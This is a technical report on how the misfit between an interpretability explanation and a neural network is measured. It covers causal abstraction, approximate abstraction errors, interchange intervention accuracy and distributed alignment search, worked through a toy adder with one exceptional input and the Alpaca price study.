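# Measuring how far an explanation of a neural network may depart from the network

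## What an explanation of a network claims and how it can leak

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple numerical operations, whose constants, called weights, are learned from data rather than set by a programmer. Anyone with a copy can follow every operation it performs on a given input, but nobody can reason with a record of millions of multiplications. The record therefore rarely helps answer the questions people ask about networks, such as whether one will behave the same way on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to replace it with something shorter, a simple algorithm that computes what the network computes, and in the same way. In this report, "explanation" means an algorithm of this kind.

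Explanations almost never fit a network exactly. An explanation's leak is any difference between its predictions and what the network does, either on ordinary runs or when an experimenter changes something inside the network. Researchers quantify leak in several ways, which measure different things.

The words "in the same way" are a large part of the claim, and it is fair to ask why they are needed. In *Research agenda*, the AI safety researcher Erik Jenner (2023) imagined a short Python program that is guaranteed to match a network's outputs closely but uses an entirely different algorithm. He conceded that such a program would still be very useful. He cared about internal structure anyway because he hypothesised that, for complicated computations, matching it is the most practical way to match outputs well across many inputs. On a narrow range of inputs, one could train a smaller model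 from scratch, but nothing guarantees that it would generalise as the original does. Jenner supported the hypothesis with little more than intuition and some examples. If it is false, leaks that show up only inside the network matter much less.

### Two graphs and a translation between them

An explanation is easier to compare with a network when both have the same form. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) write each as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for each that sets its value from the values of others. The model forms a graph of computing steps, with an arrow from one variable to another if changing only the first can change what the second one's rule returns. The network is the low-level model. Its variables are neurons or larger parts, such as whole layers, and the value a part takes on a given input is its activation. The explanation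 is the high-level model, which is a smaller graph.

An explanation also needs an alignment, which specifies which part of the network corresponds to which variable of the explanation. Geiger and colleagues define an alignment as having two parts. The first divides the network's low-level variables into separate groups, one for each high-level variable of the explanation and one for the "forgotten" variables that the explanation leaves out. The second gives each group except the forgotten one a function from its activations to a value of the corresponding high-level variable. Together, these functions form the translation map τ, which turns a state of the network into a state of the explanation.

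Geiger and colleagues' worked example is a small network that receives two pairs of shapes and outputs True if both pairs match or neither does. The explanation has one variable for "the first pair is equal", another for "the second pair is equal", and an output that compares the two. The alignment maps four neurons in the first hidden layer to the first variable and another four to the second, and leaves out the second hidden layer. Geiger and colleagues chose the weights by hand to make the fit exact. In a trained version of the same network, inspecting the weights reveals nothing. The fit appears only after a learned rotation of the activations, so the groups consist of directions in activation space instead of single neurons. An explanation therefore can't be tested until its alignment is specified.

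Geiger and colleagues also prove that every alignment breaks down into three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one (as when a range of real numbers becomes "True"). Merging variables only regroups their values, but dropping variables and merging values both discard information. A leak can therefore occur because the explanation's rule is wrong, or because the discarded information still affects the result, in which case even the best possible rule could not prevent it.

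### An adder with one exception

A network small enough to check by hand shows the difference. Its input is three digits a, b and c, each from 0 to 9, with all 1,000 combinations equally likely. In the first step, the network computes S = a + b and a flag T, which is 1 when the input is 7, 7, 7 and 0 otherwise. It computes T directly from the three digits, not from S, and passes c through unchanged. In the second step, it outputs S + c if T is 0, and outputs 0 if T is 1.

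The explanation has the same inputs, the variable S and the output S + c, but it leaves out the flag T. The alignment pairs the inputs, S and the output with the network variables of the same name and puts T in the forgotten group, so the translation map copies every value except T. On the input 7, 7, 7, the explanation predicts 21 and the network outputs 0; on every other input they agree. Without the flag, the network is essentially the adder that a Stanford AI Lab post uses to introduce causal abstraction. The flag makes the mismatch rare and large, so the choice of measure ought to matter. The sections on the individual measures give the value of each for this network.

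### The commuting square

Jenner states the requirement of an exact fit for one computing step at a time. A computation has a set of possible memory states and a function f that carries out a single step. For a graph, the memory state lists the values computed so far and marks the rest as undefined. The explanation has its own, smaller set of states and its own step, f′. Now start from some state m of the network. One route is to run the network's step and then translate the result. The other is to translate m first and then run the explanation's step. The fit is exact if both routes end in the same place for every m:

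τ(f(m)) = f′(τ(m))

Mathematicians draw this as a square, with the two steps as horizontal arrows and the translation as the vertical arrows, and say that the square commutes when both paths around it give the same result. A leak is a difference between the two results.

In the adder, the first step commutes for all 1,000 inputs. Computing S and T in the network and then dropping T gives the same S and c as computing S in the explanation. The second step fails to commute at one state, S = 14, T = 1 and c = 7, which the network reaches after the input 7, 7, 7. Running the network's second step from this state and then translating the result gives 0. Translating first leaves S = 14 and c = 7, from which the explanation computes 21.

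No other rule for f′ would fix this. The input 6, 8, 7 also leads to S = 14 and c = 7, but with T = 0, and the network outputs 21. Because the translation map discards T, both states have the same translation, and f′ would have to return both 0 and 21 for the same pair of numbers. Jenner expected that in such cases the explanation's step would have to return probabilities, and the framework would need a distribution over inputs or states to supply them. Five equally likely pairs of digits sum to 14, so given S = 14 and c = 7, a probabilistic rule would return 0 with probability 1/5 and 21 with probability 4/5. These frequencies would be correct, but the rule still could not identify the run on which the exception occurs.

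Jenner lists another limitation of the square, which is that it matches steps one to one, although several steps of a network often correspond to a single step of the explanation. He thought a moderate extension of the framework could handle this.

### Intervention, ablation and loss

Running a network normally may not test an explanation's claim about its internals. Suppose an explanation says that the Stanford AI Lab's adder, which has no flag, starts by adding the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum. A network that starts by adding the last two would also give the right answer on every input, so methods that use only outputs cannot distinguish the two. For example, Geiger and colleagues point out that LIME, a popular technique that fits a simple model to a network's behaviour near one input, gives the same explanation for networks that behave identically but differ in structure.

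An intervention, which sets an internal value by hand and lets the rest of the computation run, can separate them. In the Stanford post's example, the explanation outputs 9 on the input 1, 3, 5 and 15 on the input 4, 5, 6, where its intermediate sum is 4 + 5 = 9. Replacing the intermediate sum in the first run with the 9 from the second run changes the output to 9 + 5 = 14. The experimenter then makes the same replacement in the network, at the neuron that the alignment pairs with the intermediate sum. If the network also outputs 14, that is one piece of evidence for the explanation. The alignment holds if the network and the explanation agree in this way on all inputs. Replacing a value with one from a run on another input is called an interchange intervention.

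Geiger and colleagues build interventions into the square. The first route is to intervene on the network, run it to the end and translate the outcome. The second is to translate the intervention, apply it to the explanation and run the explanation to the end. An ordinary run is the special case in which the intervention only sets the input. This version is stricter than comparing outputs, and it depends on which interventions one allows. In the running example, the flag T has no counterpart in the explanation, so an intervention on T alone has no translation.

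Ablation is a blunter intervention that overwrites a component's activation to remove the information there. Neuroscientists similarly infer what a brain region does from what goes wrong after it is damaged. The replacement may be zero, the component's mean activation over a set of inputs, or its activation on another input drawn at random (called resampling). Some researchers add random noise instead. Ablation can show that a component matters to the output, but not what the component represents or how the network uses it.

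Researchers also need ablation whenever an explanation keeps only some of the network's components, called a circuit. The circuit still needs values from the missing components, so researchers have to choose them. Jenner thought resampling these values was generally better than setting them to zero. Resampling requires a distribution over inputs, but so does any account of approximate fit.

Experimenters often report the effect of an ablation as a change in loss. Loss measures how bad the network's outputs are by the standard used in training, and is usually averaged over many inputs. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word, or piece of a word, that came next. Loss compares the network's outputs with the correct answers, not with the explanation, and the outputs can change while the average loss stays the same.

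### Explanations with no leak

An explanation can easily have zero leak and still be useless, and Jenner gives two examples. The first is the whole network used as its own explanation, with a translation map that changes nothing. The second is a model that tracks nothing because it has only one state. Every state of the network translates into that state, and the model's step leads from it back to itself. Both squares commute. Jenner therefore added two requirements. The explanation should be as small as possible under some measure of size or complexity, and it should help predict the aspects of the output that somebody cares about.

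In *ejenner's Shortform*, Jenner later described an explanation that meets both of these conditions and is still empty. Its translation map takes any intermediate state of the network, finishes the computation from there, and returns the final output. The explanation's own step then just leaves its state unchanged. For the adder, this explanation would hold a single number between 0 and 27, and it would be correct even on 7, 7, 7. It would also carry the least information possible, since any other explanation from which one can work out the output must contain at least as much. Yet it doesn't explain how the network computes the output, because the translation map does all the computation. Jenner concluded that the map must also be simple. A reported leak therefore means little unless one also knows how large the explanation is, how much its translation map computes, and which facts about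 the output it can predict.

With an exact fit, these conditions are fixed requirements, and one chooses the simplest explanation that does not leak and that predicts what one wants. Once some leak is acceptable, the conditions become competing objectives, as ejenner noted in the same place, and somebody has to decide how much misfit to accept for a simpler explanation.

In the comments on the original agenda, Jenner and a commenter disagreed about whether to start with exact or leaky abstractions. Jenner had written in the agenda that most abstractions will not commute exactly in practice, that "they will be leaky", and had listed approximate fit as a later extension. The commenter argued that the problems leaks cause should be the central subject, because almost all abstractions leak. The commenter gave a safety result that holds only for commuting diagrams perhaps a 20% chance of being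 useful, and thought it was probably missing 90% of the work. Jenner agreed that practically every abstraction of a neural network would leak, but was unsure how much difficulty this would add. He could imagine errors accumulating and blowing up from step to step, but he also saw plenty of problems that arise without any leak, such as finding consistent abstractions efficiently. He thought it reasonable to begin with the exact case as long as the insights carried over. He had already started on the leaky case and was optimistic.

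The commenter's percentages are guesses, and Jenner was right that some lessons carry over. For example, empty explanations are just as much of a problem for approximate measures. But the exact theory doesn't account for the trade-off between leak and size, which is hard to avoid in real networks. In the adder, the trade-off involves a single variable, T. Adding T makes the explanation larger but removes the leak entirely. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the input 7, 7, 7 matters, and this depends on whether someone wants the typical output or wants to detect inputs that the network handles by an unusual mechanism.

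## Approximate causal abstraction as a distance between models

The square either commutes or it doesn't, and for the adder with the flag it doesn't, because of one input in a thousand. To get a number instead, we have to choose how to measure the distance between the results of the two routes, and how to combine these distances over many inputs and interventions.

### The exact definition and its allowed interventions

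Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, started from an older definition that compares only probabilities. It counts a high-level model as an exact description of a low-level one if both give the same probabilities to the high-level outcomes after each intervention of interest. They objected that a convenient choice of probabilities can hide almost any difference. In their example, they took two unrelated models, allowed no interventions, and gave each model a single input with probability 1. Each translation map sent everything to the one state the other model reaches. Each model then counts as an exact description of the other. The adder has a milder version of the problem, because the explanation without the flag becomes exact if the input 7, 7, 7 has probability zero and no one intervenes on T.

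Their own definition, τ-abstraction, does without probabilities. It separates the values a model computes from those that arrive from outside, and a full set of outside values is a context. For the adder, a context is a triple of digits. An explanation is a τ-abstraction of a network under three conditions:

- Every state of the explanation is the translation of some state of the network.
- The interventions allowed on the explanation are exactly the translations of those allowed on the network.
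- One can pair each context of the network with a context of the explanation, leaving none of the explanation's contexts out, so that both routes around the square end in the same state for every context and every allowed intervention.

The list of allowed interventions is needed because many interventions on a detailed model have no sensible counterpart in a coarse one. Beckers and Halpern describe an election with 99 voters in three groups, where the high-level model keeps only the number of yes votes in each group. Setting the votes of a whole group fixes that group's total, but it isn't clear what setting only voter 3's vote should correspond to in the high-level model, so they exclude such interventions.

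They also translate interventions, by translating every network state compatible with the intervention. If the result is exactly the set of explanation states in which certain variables have certain values, then the translated intervention sets those variables to those values. Otherwise the intervention has no translation. In the adder, setting S to 18 translates into setting S to 18. Setting T to 1 leaves every combination of S and output possible, so it translates into doing nothing, even though the explanation has no variable that matches T. Interventions on T can therefore go on the list under this rule, but not under the simpler variable-by-variable reading used so far.

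### Three ways to add up the misfit

In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) kept this framework but relaxed "the same state" to "a nearby state". Their running example is a 2016 climate model that Eberhardt and other researchers learned from maps of wind and sea surface temperature over the equatorial Pacific. The model reduced the maps to a few high-level states, one of which matched El Niño, but its predictions were only roughly right. Beckers and colleagues hold that high-level models in science are generally approximate in this way.

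Write u for a context, i for an allowed intervention on the network, and ω(i) for its translation. L(u, i) is the state the network ends in, and H(u′, ω(i)) is the state the explanation ends in, starting from the context u′ paired with u. With a distance d between states of the explanation, the error on a single run is

e(u, i) = d( τ(L(u, i)), H(u′, ω(i)) )

The simplest way to turn these errors into one number is to take the largest:

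max over i and u of e(u, i)

If this distance is at most α, the explanation is a "τ-α approximate abstraction" of the network. When α = 0, the abstraction is exact.

Given probabilities for the contexts, one can average over contexts instead, while still taking the worst intervention:

max over i of Σ Pr(u) e(u, i), summing over u

An average treats a small error on every input like a large error on a few. For users who worry mainly about serious mistakes, Beckers and colleagues offer the probability of an error of at least some size β, again for the worst intervention:

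max over i of Pr( e(u, i) ≥ β )

They write out this last version only for two models with the same variables, and leave the reader to extend it to explanations with fewer variables.

An explanation of a neural network should predict what the network does with the input it actually received, so the calculations below match each triple of digits with itself. Beckers and colleagues instead pair the contexts in whichever way makes the distance smallest, because they think the pairing plays no major role. For an adder without a flag, however, an explanation that outputs S + 9 − c is wrong on every input, since c and 9 − c are never equal, but pairing each c with 9 − c makes it exact.

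### Why the distance is left to the user

Beckers and colleagues leave the distance d open because what counts as a large error depends on what the model is for. In their example, a model has five variables, including a person's gender and height, and d is the square root of a weighted sum of squared differences. A researcher who doesn't care about gender gives it weight zero, and another might give height weight zero. The two could then rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. Strictly, a weight of zero breaks Beckers and colleagues' requirement that different states have a positive distance. If gender has weight zero, an explanation could reach α = 0 while getting gender wrong every time. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) also leaves the choice open, with an abstraction error that can use any distance or divergence between distributions.

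An α therefore means little unless d is also stated. For the adder, the natural choice of d is the absolute difference between the two outputs, which each range from 0 to 27. A cruder distance is 0 if the outputs agree and 1 if they don't, which makes the average error the share of inputs with a wrong prediction. Interchange intervention accuracy is a special case built on this distance.

Beckers and colleagues also considered distances that compare the graphs of two models. The structural Hamming distance counts the pairs of variables whose connecting arrows differ, so it doesn't compare the effects of interventions. A later alternative counts the pairs of variables for which setting one has a different effect on the other in the two models. It doesn't measure how much the effects differ, and it covers only interventions on single variables, so it can't detect differences that appear only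 when several variables are set together. Neither distance applies when the explanation has fewer variables than the network.

### The adder under two lists of interventions

The table gives all three measures for the adder and its explanation without the flag, with β = 10. Both rows include ordinary runs, in which nobody sets anything.

| What the experimenter may set | Largest error | Worst expected error | Worst probability of an error of at least 10 |
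|---|---|---|---|
| S only | 25 | 0.025 | 0.001 |
| S and T | 27 | 22.5 | 1 |

If only S may change, the two models disagree only on 7, 7, 7. There the network outputs 0 whatever S is, because it computes T directly from the digits. The explanation outputs S + 7, which reaches 25 when S is 18, the largest sum of two digits. Spread over 1,000 equally likely inputs, that is an expected error of 0.025. (Only the 25 depends on matching each triple with itself. Swapping 7, 7, 7 with 7, 7, 0 would bring it down to 18.)

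If the experimenter may also set T, the worst intervention sets S to 18 and T to 1. The network then outputs 0 on every input, while the explanation outputs 18 + c. The error is at least 18, averages 22.5, and reaches 27 when c is 9.

Both rows use the same network, explanation, alignment and distance. They differ only in the list of interventions, but the expected error is 900 times as large in the second row. The largest error is nearly the same in both, but finding it in the first row requires trying the right input, and a random sample of 100 inputs has about a 90% chance of missing it. In the second row, a single run with T set to 1 will usually expose the flag. So the list of allowed interventions largely determines whether a measure detects a rare mechanism.

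The longer list is not necessarily the right one, however. Without intervention, T equals 1 only when S is 14, so the state behind the 22.5 never occurs in ordinary use, and the number does not measure how often the explanation will fail in ordinary use. The shorter list gets that frequency right but makes the flag easy to overlook. Someone who left T out of the explanation because they didn't know about it also won't think to put it on the list, unless they routinely intervene on the variables the explanation omits, which may be most of the variables in a large network.

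### Weighting the ways of carrying out an intervention

Beckers and colleagues worried instead that judging an abstraction by its worst case over all low-level interventions is too harsh. Abstractions are often meant to leave out rare boundary cases, as when people apply the ideal gas law only to gases in equilibrium. Their example is setting the temperature of a room to 70°F. Superheating one corner and freezing the rest could produce that average, but nobody means this by setting the temperature, and someone who knows that the heater has a fan also knows it is unlikely.

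They capture this knowledge with an intervention distribution, which gives, for each intervention j on the explanation, the probability Pr(i | j) that someone carries it out through the low-level intervention i. The distance becomes

max over j of Σ Pr(u) Σ Pr(i | j) e(u, i), summing over u and over i

so the worst case now covers only the interventions on the explanation. Every allowed way of carrying out j must have a positive probability, but that probability can be tiny.

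In the adder, one can carry out "set S to 18" by setting S and leaving T alone, or by setting S and also setting T to 1. If the second way has a probability of 1%, the expected error is 0.01 × 22.5 + 0.99 × 0.025, or about 0.25. That is ten times the error for S alone and a ninetieth of the worst-case error. For a heater, physics determines the probabilities. In a neural network, the experimenter chooses how to carry out the intervention, so the probabilities describe the test and not the network. An expected error is hard to interpret if these probabilities aren't reported with it.

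### How errors combine

People often simplify in stages, and it would help to be able to calculate the total error from the error of each stage. Beckers and colleagues show that the order of the stages matters. If an explanation fits a network exactly, and a rougher explanation over the same variables makes predictions within α of the first explanation's, then the rougher explanation is within α of the network.

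If someone first replaces the network with a simplified network that stays within α of it, and then explains the simplified network exactly, the explanation is only guaranteed to stay within kα of the original network. (The ideal gas law follows this order. One first assumes that the particles collide without friction, and then replaces their kinetic energies with a temperature.) The factor k is the largest ratio, over all contexts and allowed interventions, of the distance between the two networks' states after translation to the distance between them before it. It can be large when a translation map turns activations into a few discrete values. For example, suppose the map sends activations of at least 0.5 to True and the rest to False, and True and False are at distance 1. If the two networks have activations of 0.49 and 0.51, these are 0.02 apart before translation and 1 apart after it,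 so k is at least 50.

Both results start from separate stages and add them together. Conversely, an approximate explanation cannot always be split into an exact abstraction and an approximation. In one counterexample, three variables form a chain in which X₂ copies X₁ and X₃ copies X₂. The alignment groups X₁ and X₃ into one high-level variable and maps X₂ to a second. Setting X₂ changes X₃, so the first high-level variable must depend on the second. Setting X₁ and X₃ together changes X₂, so the second must also depend on the first. No explanation without a loop can fit exactly, so there is no exact explanation for the given one to approximate.

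The other order of splitting does work whenever each high-level variable has its own separate group of low-level variables, as in the alignments of Geiger and colleagues. The explanation then exactly fits some other network with the same variables but different rules. For the adder, this is the network that ignores T in its second step. An approximate explanation can therefore usefully be read as a correct account of a different network. But the theorem doesn't bound how far that network is from the real one, and the time needed to construct it grows with the number of contexts, which is impractically large for a language model. If two high-level variables draw on the same low-level variable, this order of splitting can also fail.

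The factor k comes from measuring distances differently at the two levels. Rischel and Weichwald wanted an abstraction error that is compositional, meaning that the error of a chain of abstractions is at most the sum of its links' errors. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) uses an error of this type that Rischel had proposed earlier. It compares the probability distributions at the ends of the two routes by their Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and, in its usual scaling, 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Sending two distributions through the same map never increases this distance, so translation cannot magnify an error. This guarantee applies to chains of increasingly coarse models, but not to successive causes within one model, where errors can grow from step to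 step.

Compositionality comes with two drawbacks, which the adder illustrates. When someone sets S to 18, the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two output distributions is about 0.022. The distance doesn't depend on how far apart two numbers are, so it would be the same if the network output 17 on the exceptional input instead of 0, even though the explanation would then be off by 8 rather than 25. It also compares distributions rather than individual runs. The explanation that outputs S + 9 − c is wrong on every input of the plain adder, but its error is zero here too, because 9 − c is as evenly spread over the digits as c is.

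### Inconsistency and lost information

A one-state explanation makes the square commute trivially, which was one of Jenner's reasons for adding further conditions to an exact fit. Zennaro and colleagues found that such explanations also cause a problem for measuring error. In their example, one laboratory models how smoking leads to tar deposits and then to lung cancer, and another has a smaller model in which smoking affects a health index. The smaller model has an inconsistency of about 0.385, but a single-state model has an inconsistency of 0, so by this measure the first laboratory should prefer the single-state model.

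Zennaro and colleagues respond by also allowing routes that run downwards, from the explanation to the network. A high-level value usually corresponds to several low-level ones, and their downward map spreads the probability evenly over them. They concede that this may be physically meaningless. Allowing both directions gives four measures, which differ in where the intervention starts and where one compares the results.

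| Measure | Intervention starts in | Results compared in |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional consistency | low-level model | high-level model |
| Interventional information loss | low-level model | low-level model |
| Interventional superresolution information loss | high-level model | high-level model |
| Interventional superresolution consistency | high-level model | low-level model |

Interventional information loss is measured by translating a low-level intervention up to the high-level model, running that model, translating the outcome back down and comparing it with the low-level model's outcome. A one-state high-level model generally does badly, because translating its only state back down gives nothing specific to the intervention. Zennaro and colleagues prove that this measure is never smaller than the other three, so a small value guarantees that all four are small. They also prove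 that superresolution information loss is never larger than the others.

Minimising information loss is not always the best choice. In one experiment, two versions of a small health model were learned from a larger simulated one, the first by minimising inconsistency and the second by minimising information loss. With smoking set to 0, the first version agreed closely with the larger model on the probability of a positive health index (0.600 against 0.607), while the second did not (0.498 against 0.413). The ranking reversed when the small model's result was fed back into the larger one to predict car accidents. The correct probability was 0.679, and the version that minimised information loss gave 0.427, which was still far off but closer than the other version's 0.256.

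For the adder, all four measures coincide. The translation map copies S and the output unchanged, so translating to the high-level model and back loses nothing. The missing flag doesn't count as lost information, because Rischel's definition of abstraction, which Zennaro and colleagues adopt, lets the modeller declare some low-level variables relevant and ignore the rest. *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (Zennaro, 2022) found that earlier proposals disagreed on whether a modeller may ignore whole variables, but all agreed that every low-level outcome needs a translation, however unlikely. "Information loss" in the 2023 measures therefore covers merging values but not dropping variables, and the tests never include an intervention on T.

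Zennaro and colleagues also varied the set of interventions over which they took the worst case. To predict lung cancer from environmental conditions, they chose among candidate abstractions by superresolution information loss. The high-level model gave probabilities of 0.445, 0.555 and 0.655 for three environments. Taking the worst case over all causal interventions led to an abstraction that gave 0.194, 0.271 and 0.438. Using only the interventions that set all the direct causes of a variable led to one that gave 0.563, 0.730 and 0.807, which is closer but still not accurate. Adding interventions to the list helped to expose the adder's flag, but when the same list is used to choose the explanation, an abstraction chosen to do tolerably on many interventions can do worse on the ones somebody cares about.

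### Bounding and learning approximate abstractions

The averages so far all assume one fixed distribution over contexts. If the share of inputs equal to 7, 7, 7 rose by one percentage point, the adder's expected error with S set to 18 would go from 0.025 to about 0.27. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, take the worst case over all distributions within a chosen radius of the observed one, while still averaging over interventions. With a radius of zero, this is the usual average for a single distribution, and as the radius grows without limit, it approaches requiring the explanation to hold for every distribution.

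They learn a translation map in the form of a matrix A, and prove a bound on its expected squared error under the worst shift. The bound is the average over interventions of

( r_H + ‖Z‖ + r_L ‖A‖ )²

Here Z is the mismatch on the original data, r_L and r_H limit how far the noise in the low-level and high-level data may shift, and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix A can stretch a vector. ‖A‖ plays the same role as the factor k of Beckers and colleagues, so a map that magnifies small differences gets a weaker guarantee.

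In tests with heavily corrupted data, the gain ranged from doubtful to very large. On battery manufacturing data, the average error was 297 with the radius taken from the theory and 320 with a radius of zero, and both figures varied by about 150 or more between runs. On coloured images of handwritten digits, the errors were 215 and 22,201, though a simple least-squares method had an error of 471. With little or no corruption, a radius of zero did slightly better in the linear simulations. The theory also gives the radius needed to cover the true distribution. For a model with d variables (more than two), this radius shrinks like N^(−1/d) with the number of samples N, so halving it takes 2^d times as much data. That is 1,024 times as much for ten variables, and no practical amount of data would be enough for a neural network layer with thousands of neurons.

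Felekis and colleagues assume that one already knows the graphs of both models, the set of interventions and their translations. Such assumptions are common. *Learning Sufficient Extensions of Linear Causal Abstractions* (2026) sorts learning methods by what they assume. One of these methods requires both full models and the pairing of their variables, and learns only how to translate values. A method that starts from a given list of interventions cannot show that T is missing from the list.

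*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) learns a high-level model from low-level data instead of assuming that one is known. The method assumes that a small number of hidden factors carry all the influence between low-level variables, and that each factor has at least one variable that feeds only into it and at least one that depends only on it. If the learned rules never magnify a change in their inputs by more than a fixed multiple, the abstraction error is bounded by a linear function of the training objective, so better training also tightens the bound. In 13 sets of simulations where the true factors are theoretically recoverable up to rescaling, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. When all the rules were non-linear, the correlation fell to 0.63. The paper also tests the method on a network trained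 to recognise multiples of 6, but analyses the result only qualitatively.

Saulus and colleagues bound an error averaged over interventions as well as contexts, which removes the last worst case from the definition of Beckers and colleagues. For the adder, suppose every test sets S to 18 and one in a thousand also sets T to 1. The average error is then about 0.05, although the explanation is wrong by at least 18 on every test that sets T.

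## Interchange intervention accuracy

Many researchers who test explanations of neural networks use interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) rather than choosing a new distance and a new list of interventions each time. IIA uses interchange interventions and the 0–1 distance, which is 0 when two outputs agree and 1 when they differ.

Each test uses two inputs, a base and a source. The alignment pairs variables in the explanation with activations in the network. The experimenter runs the network on the base, but sets one of these activations to the value it has on the source. They then make the same swap for the paired variable in the explanation. The test succeeds if the network and the explanation give the same output, and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of tests that succeed.

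In the adder, suppose the base is 2, 6, 3 and the source is 9, 4, 1. The sum S is 13 on the source, so after the swap both the explanation and the network output 13 + 3 = 16. If the base is 7, 7, 7 instead, the explanation outputs 13 + 7 = 20 but the network outputs 0, because the swap doesn't change the flag T. Every test with this base fails. All the others succeed, including those with 7, 7, 7 as the source, because the swap copies only S = 14 from the source. Since 1,000 of the million ordered pairs have 7, 7, 7 as their base, IIA is 99.9%.

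Write b for the base, s for the source, and i_s for the intervention that sets the aligned activation to its value on s. In the notation used for approximate abstraction,

IIA = (1/|D|) Σ 1[ τ(L(b, i_s)) = H(b, ω(i_s)) ], summing over the pairs (b, s) in D

D is the set of test pairs, and 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. An explanation with several variables can take each variable's value from a different source input. With N inputs and k sources there are N^(k+1) combinations, so for most networks D is a sample. The measured IIA therefore has a sampling error, which a later section covers.

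So 1 − IIA is an average error with a 0–1 distance. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe IIA as a special case of a scheme in which the user chooses a similarity between states, a probability for each intervention, and a statistic that combines the results. Beckers and colleagues took the worst intervention, whereas IIA also averages over interventions. The worst intervention for the adder sets S to 18, but only one source in a hundred has that sum. If the distance is the absolute difference, the average error is 0.016 over all pairs and 0.025 for the worst intervention. The 0–1 distance also ignores the size of an error, so IIA would still be 99.9% if the network were off by only 1 on 7, 7, 7.

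Since the replacement values come from real runs, nobody needs to know in advance which activation stands for S = 13. Whatever activation the network has on the source counts as 13, because the explanation computes 13 there. The translation map only has to be known for the inputs and outputs. But the tests never set T on its own, and even an IIA of 100% doesn't prove an exact fit, for reasons explained in the comparison of the measures.

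### Learning which directions to swap

An experimenter must decide where the network represents a variable before swapping activations. Trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons, and there are too many possible groups of neurons to try them all. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the alignment between variables and neural representations instead of trying every group.

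Their small example is a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that should output True only if both are 1. The explanation copies the inputs into two variables and checks that both are True. The network rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees to get the values of two hidden neurons, adds them, and outputs True if the sum exceeds 1.8. It gives the right answer on all four inputs. Suppose each variable is paired with one hidden neuron, the base input is (0, 1), and the source input is (1, 1). In the explanation, replacing the first variable's value with its value from the source changes it to True, so the output becomes True. In the network, the same swap changes the first neuron from −0.34 to 0.60, which brings the sum to only 1.54, so the output stays False. Rotating the hidden pair back by 20 degrees before swapping recovers the original inputs, and every swap then has the predicted effect.

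The wrong alignment still has an IIA of about 94%, because swapping the first neuron fails on only this one of the 16 possible pairs. A network that always outputs False would score 75%, since the explanation predicts False for 12 of the 16 pairs.

DAS searches for such a rotation automatically. It multiplies the base and source activations by an orthogonal matrix R (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection), replaces k coordinates of the rotated base with those of the rotated source, and rotates the result back. The rest of the network then runs as usual. Gradient descent adjusts R, with the network's weights frozen, to make the outputs after a swap match the explanation's predictions as closely as possible.

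Geiger, Wu and colleagues found alignments with an IIA of 100% on two tasks. One was comparing two pairs of shapes, as described earlier. In the other, a language model had to decide whether one sentence implies another that differs from it by a single word. The explanation had a variable for whether the word in the first sentence entails its replacement in the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the directions for this variable could be split into one representation of each word, and swapping both representations had the same effect as swapping the relation between the words. IIA therefore can't distinguish a part of the network that holds a variable from one that holds only the information needed to compute it later.

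### The Alpaca study

In DAS, the experimenter must choose k, the number of coordinates to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns this number too, using a soft mask over the coordinates that hardens during training. The paper applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model whose activation at each text position is a vector of 4,096 numbers.

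The prompt gave Alpaca a lower price, an upper price and an amount, and told it to answer yes only if the amount lay between the two prices. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues had kept the gap between the prices to between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars because Alpaca made errors outside that range. They compared four explanations:

- Left boundary: check whether the amount is above the lower price, then do the rest in one step.
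- Left and right boundary: check each price separately, then combine the two results.
- Mid-point distance: compute the mid-point of the two prices, then check whether the amount is close enough to it.
- Bracket identity: store the two prices together as an interval, then check whether the amount falls inside it.

All four give the correct answer on every input, so ordinary runs can't distinguish them. Wu and colleagues searched seven of Alpaca's 32 layers at a series of positions in the text, with three random starts for each. The best IIA was 0.90 for the left boundary, 0.86 for both boundaries, 0.70 for the mid-point and 0.72 for the bracket. Each is the highest score from many searches, so all four are somewhat optimistic. The boundary checks seemed to form around layer 10, shortly after the amount, and each variable needed only 5–10% of the dimensions.

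The alignments also worked in new settings. A rotation learned with prices of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars gave an IIA of 0.94, and 0.95 when applied to prices of 2.51 and 5.51. The IIA for both boundaries was 0.83 both with irrelevant text before the instruction and when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no".

### Task accuracy and chance

Much of the gap between an IIA of 0.86 and a perfect score comes from Alpaca's wrong answers. When the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the test only checks whether Alpaca's ordinary answer matches the explanation's. Since all four explanations always give the correct answer, the success rate on such pairs is Alpaca's task accuracy. More generally, an explanation that makes no mistakes will depart from the network wherever the network makes one. IIA can exceed task accuracy, as the 0.90 for the left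 boundary does, and Wu and colleagues attribute this to swaps that happen to leave the model in a better state. They also point out that an explanation that predicted the model's errors could reach 100%. This happens with the adder, where including T in the explanation raises IIA from 99.9% to 100%.

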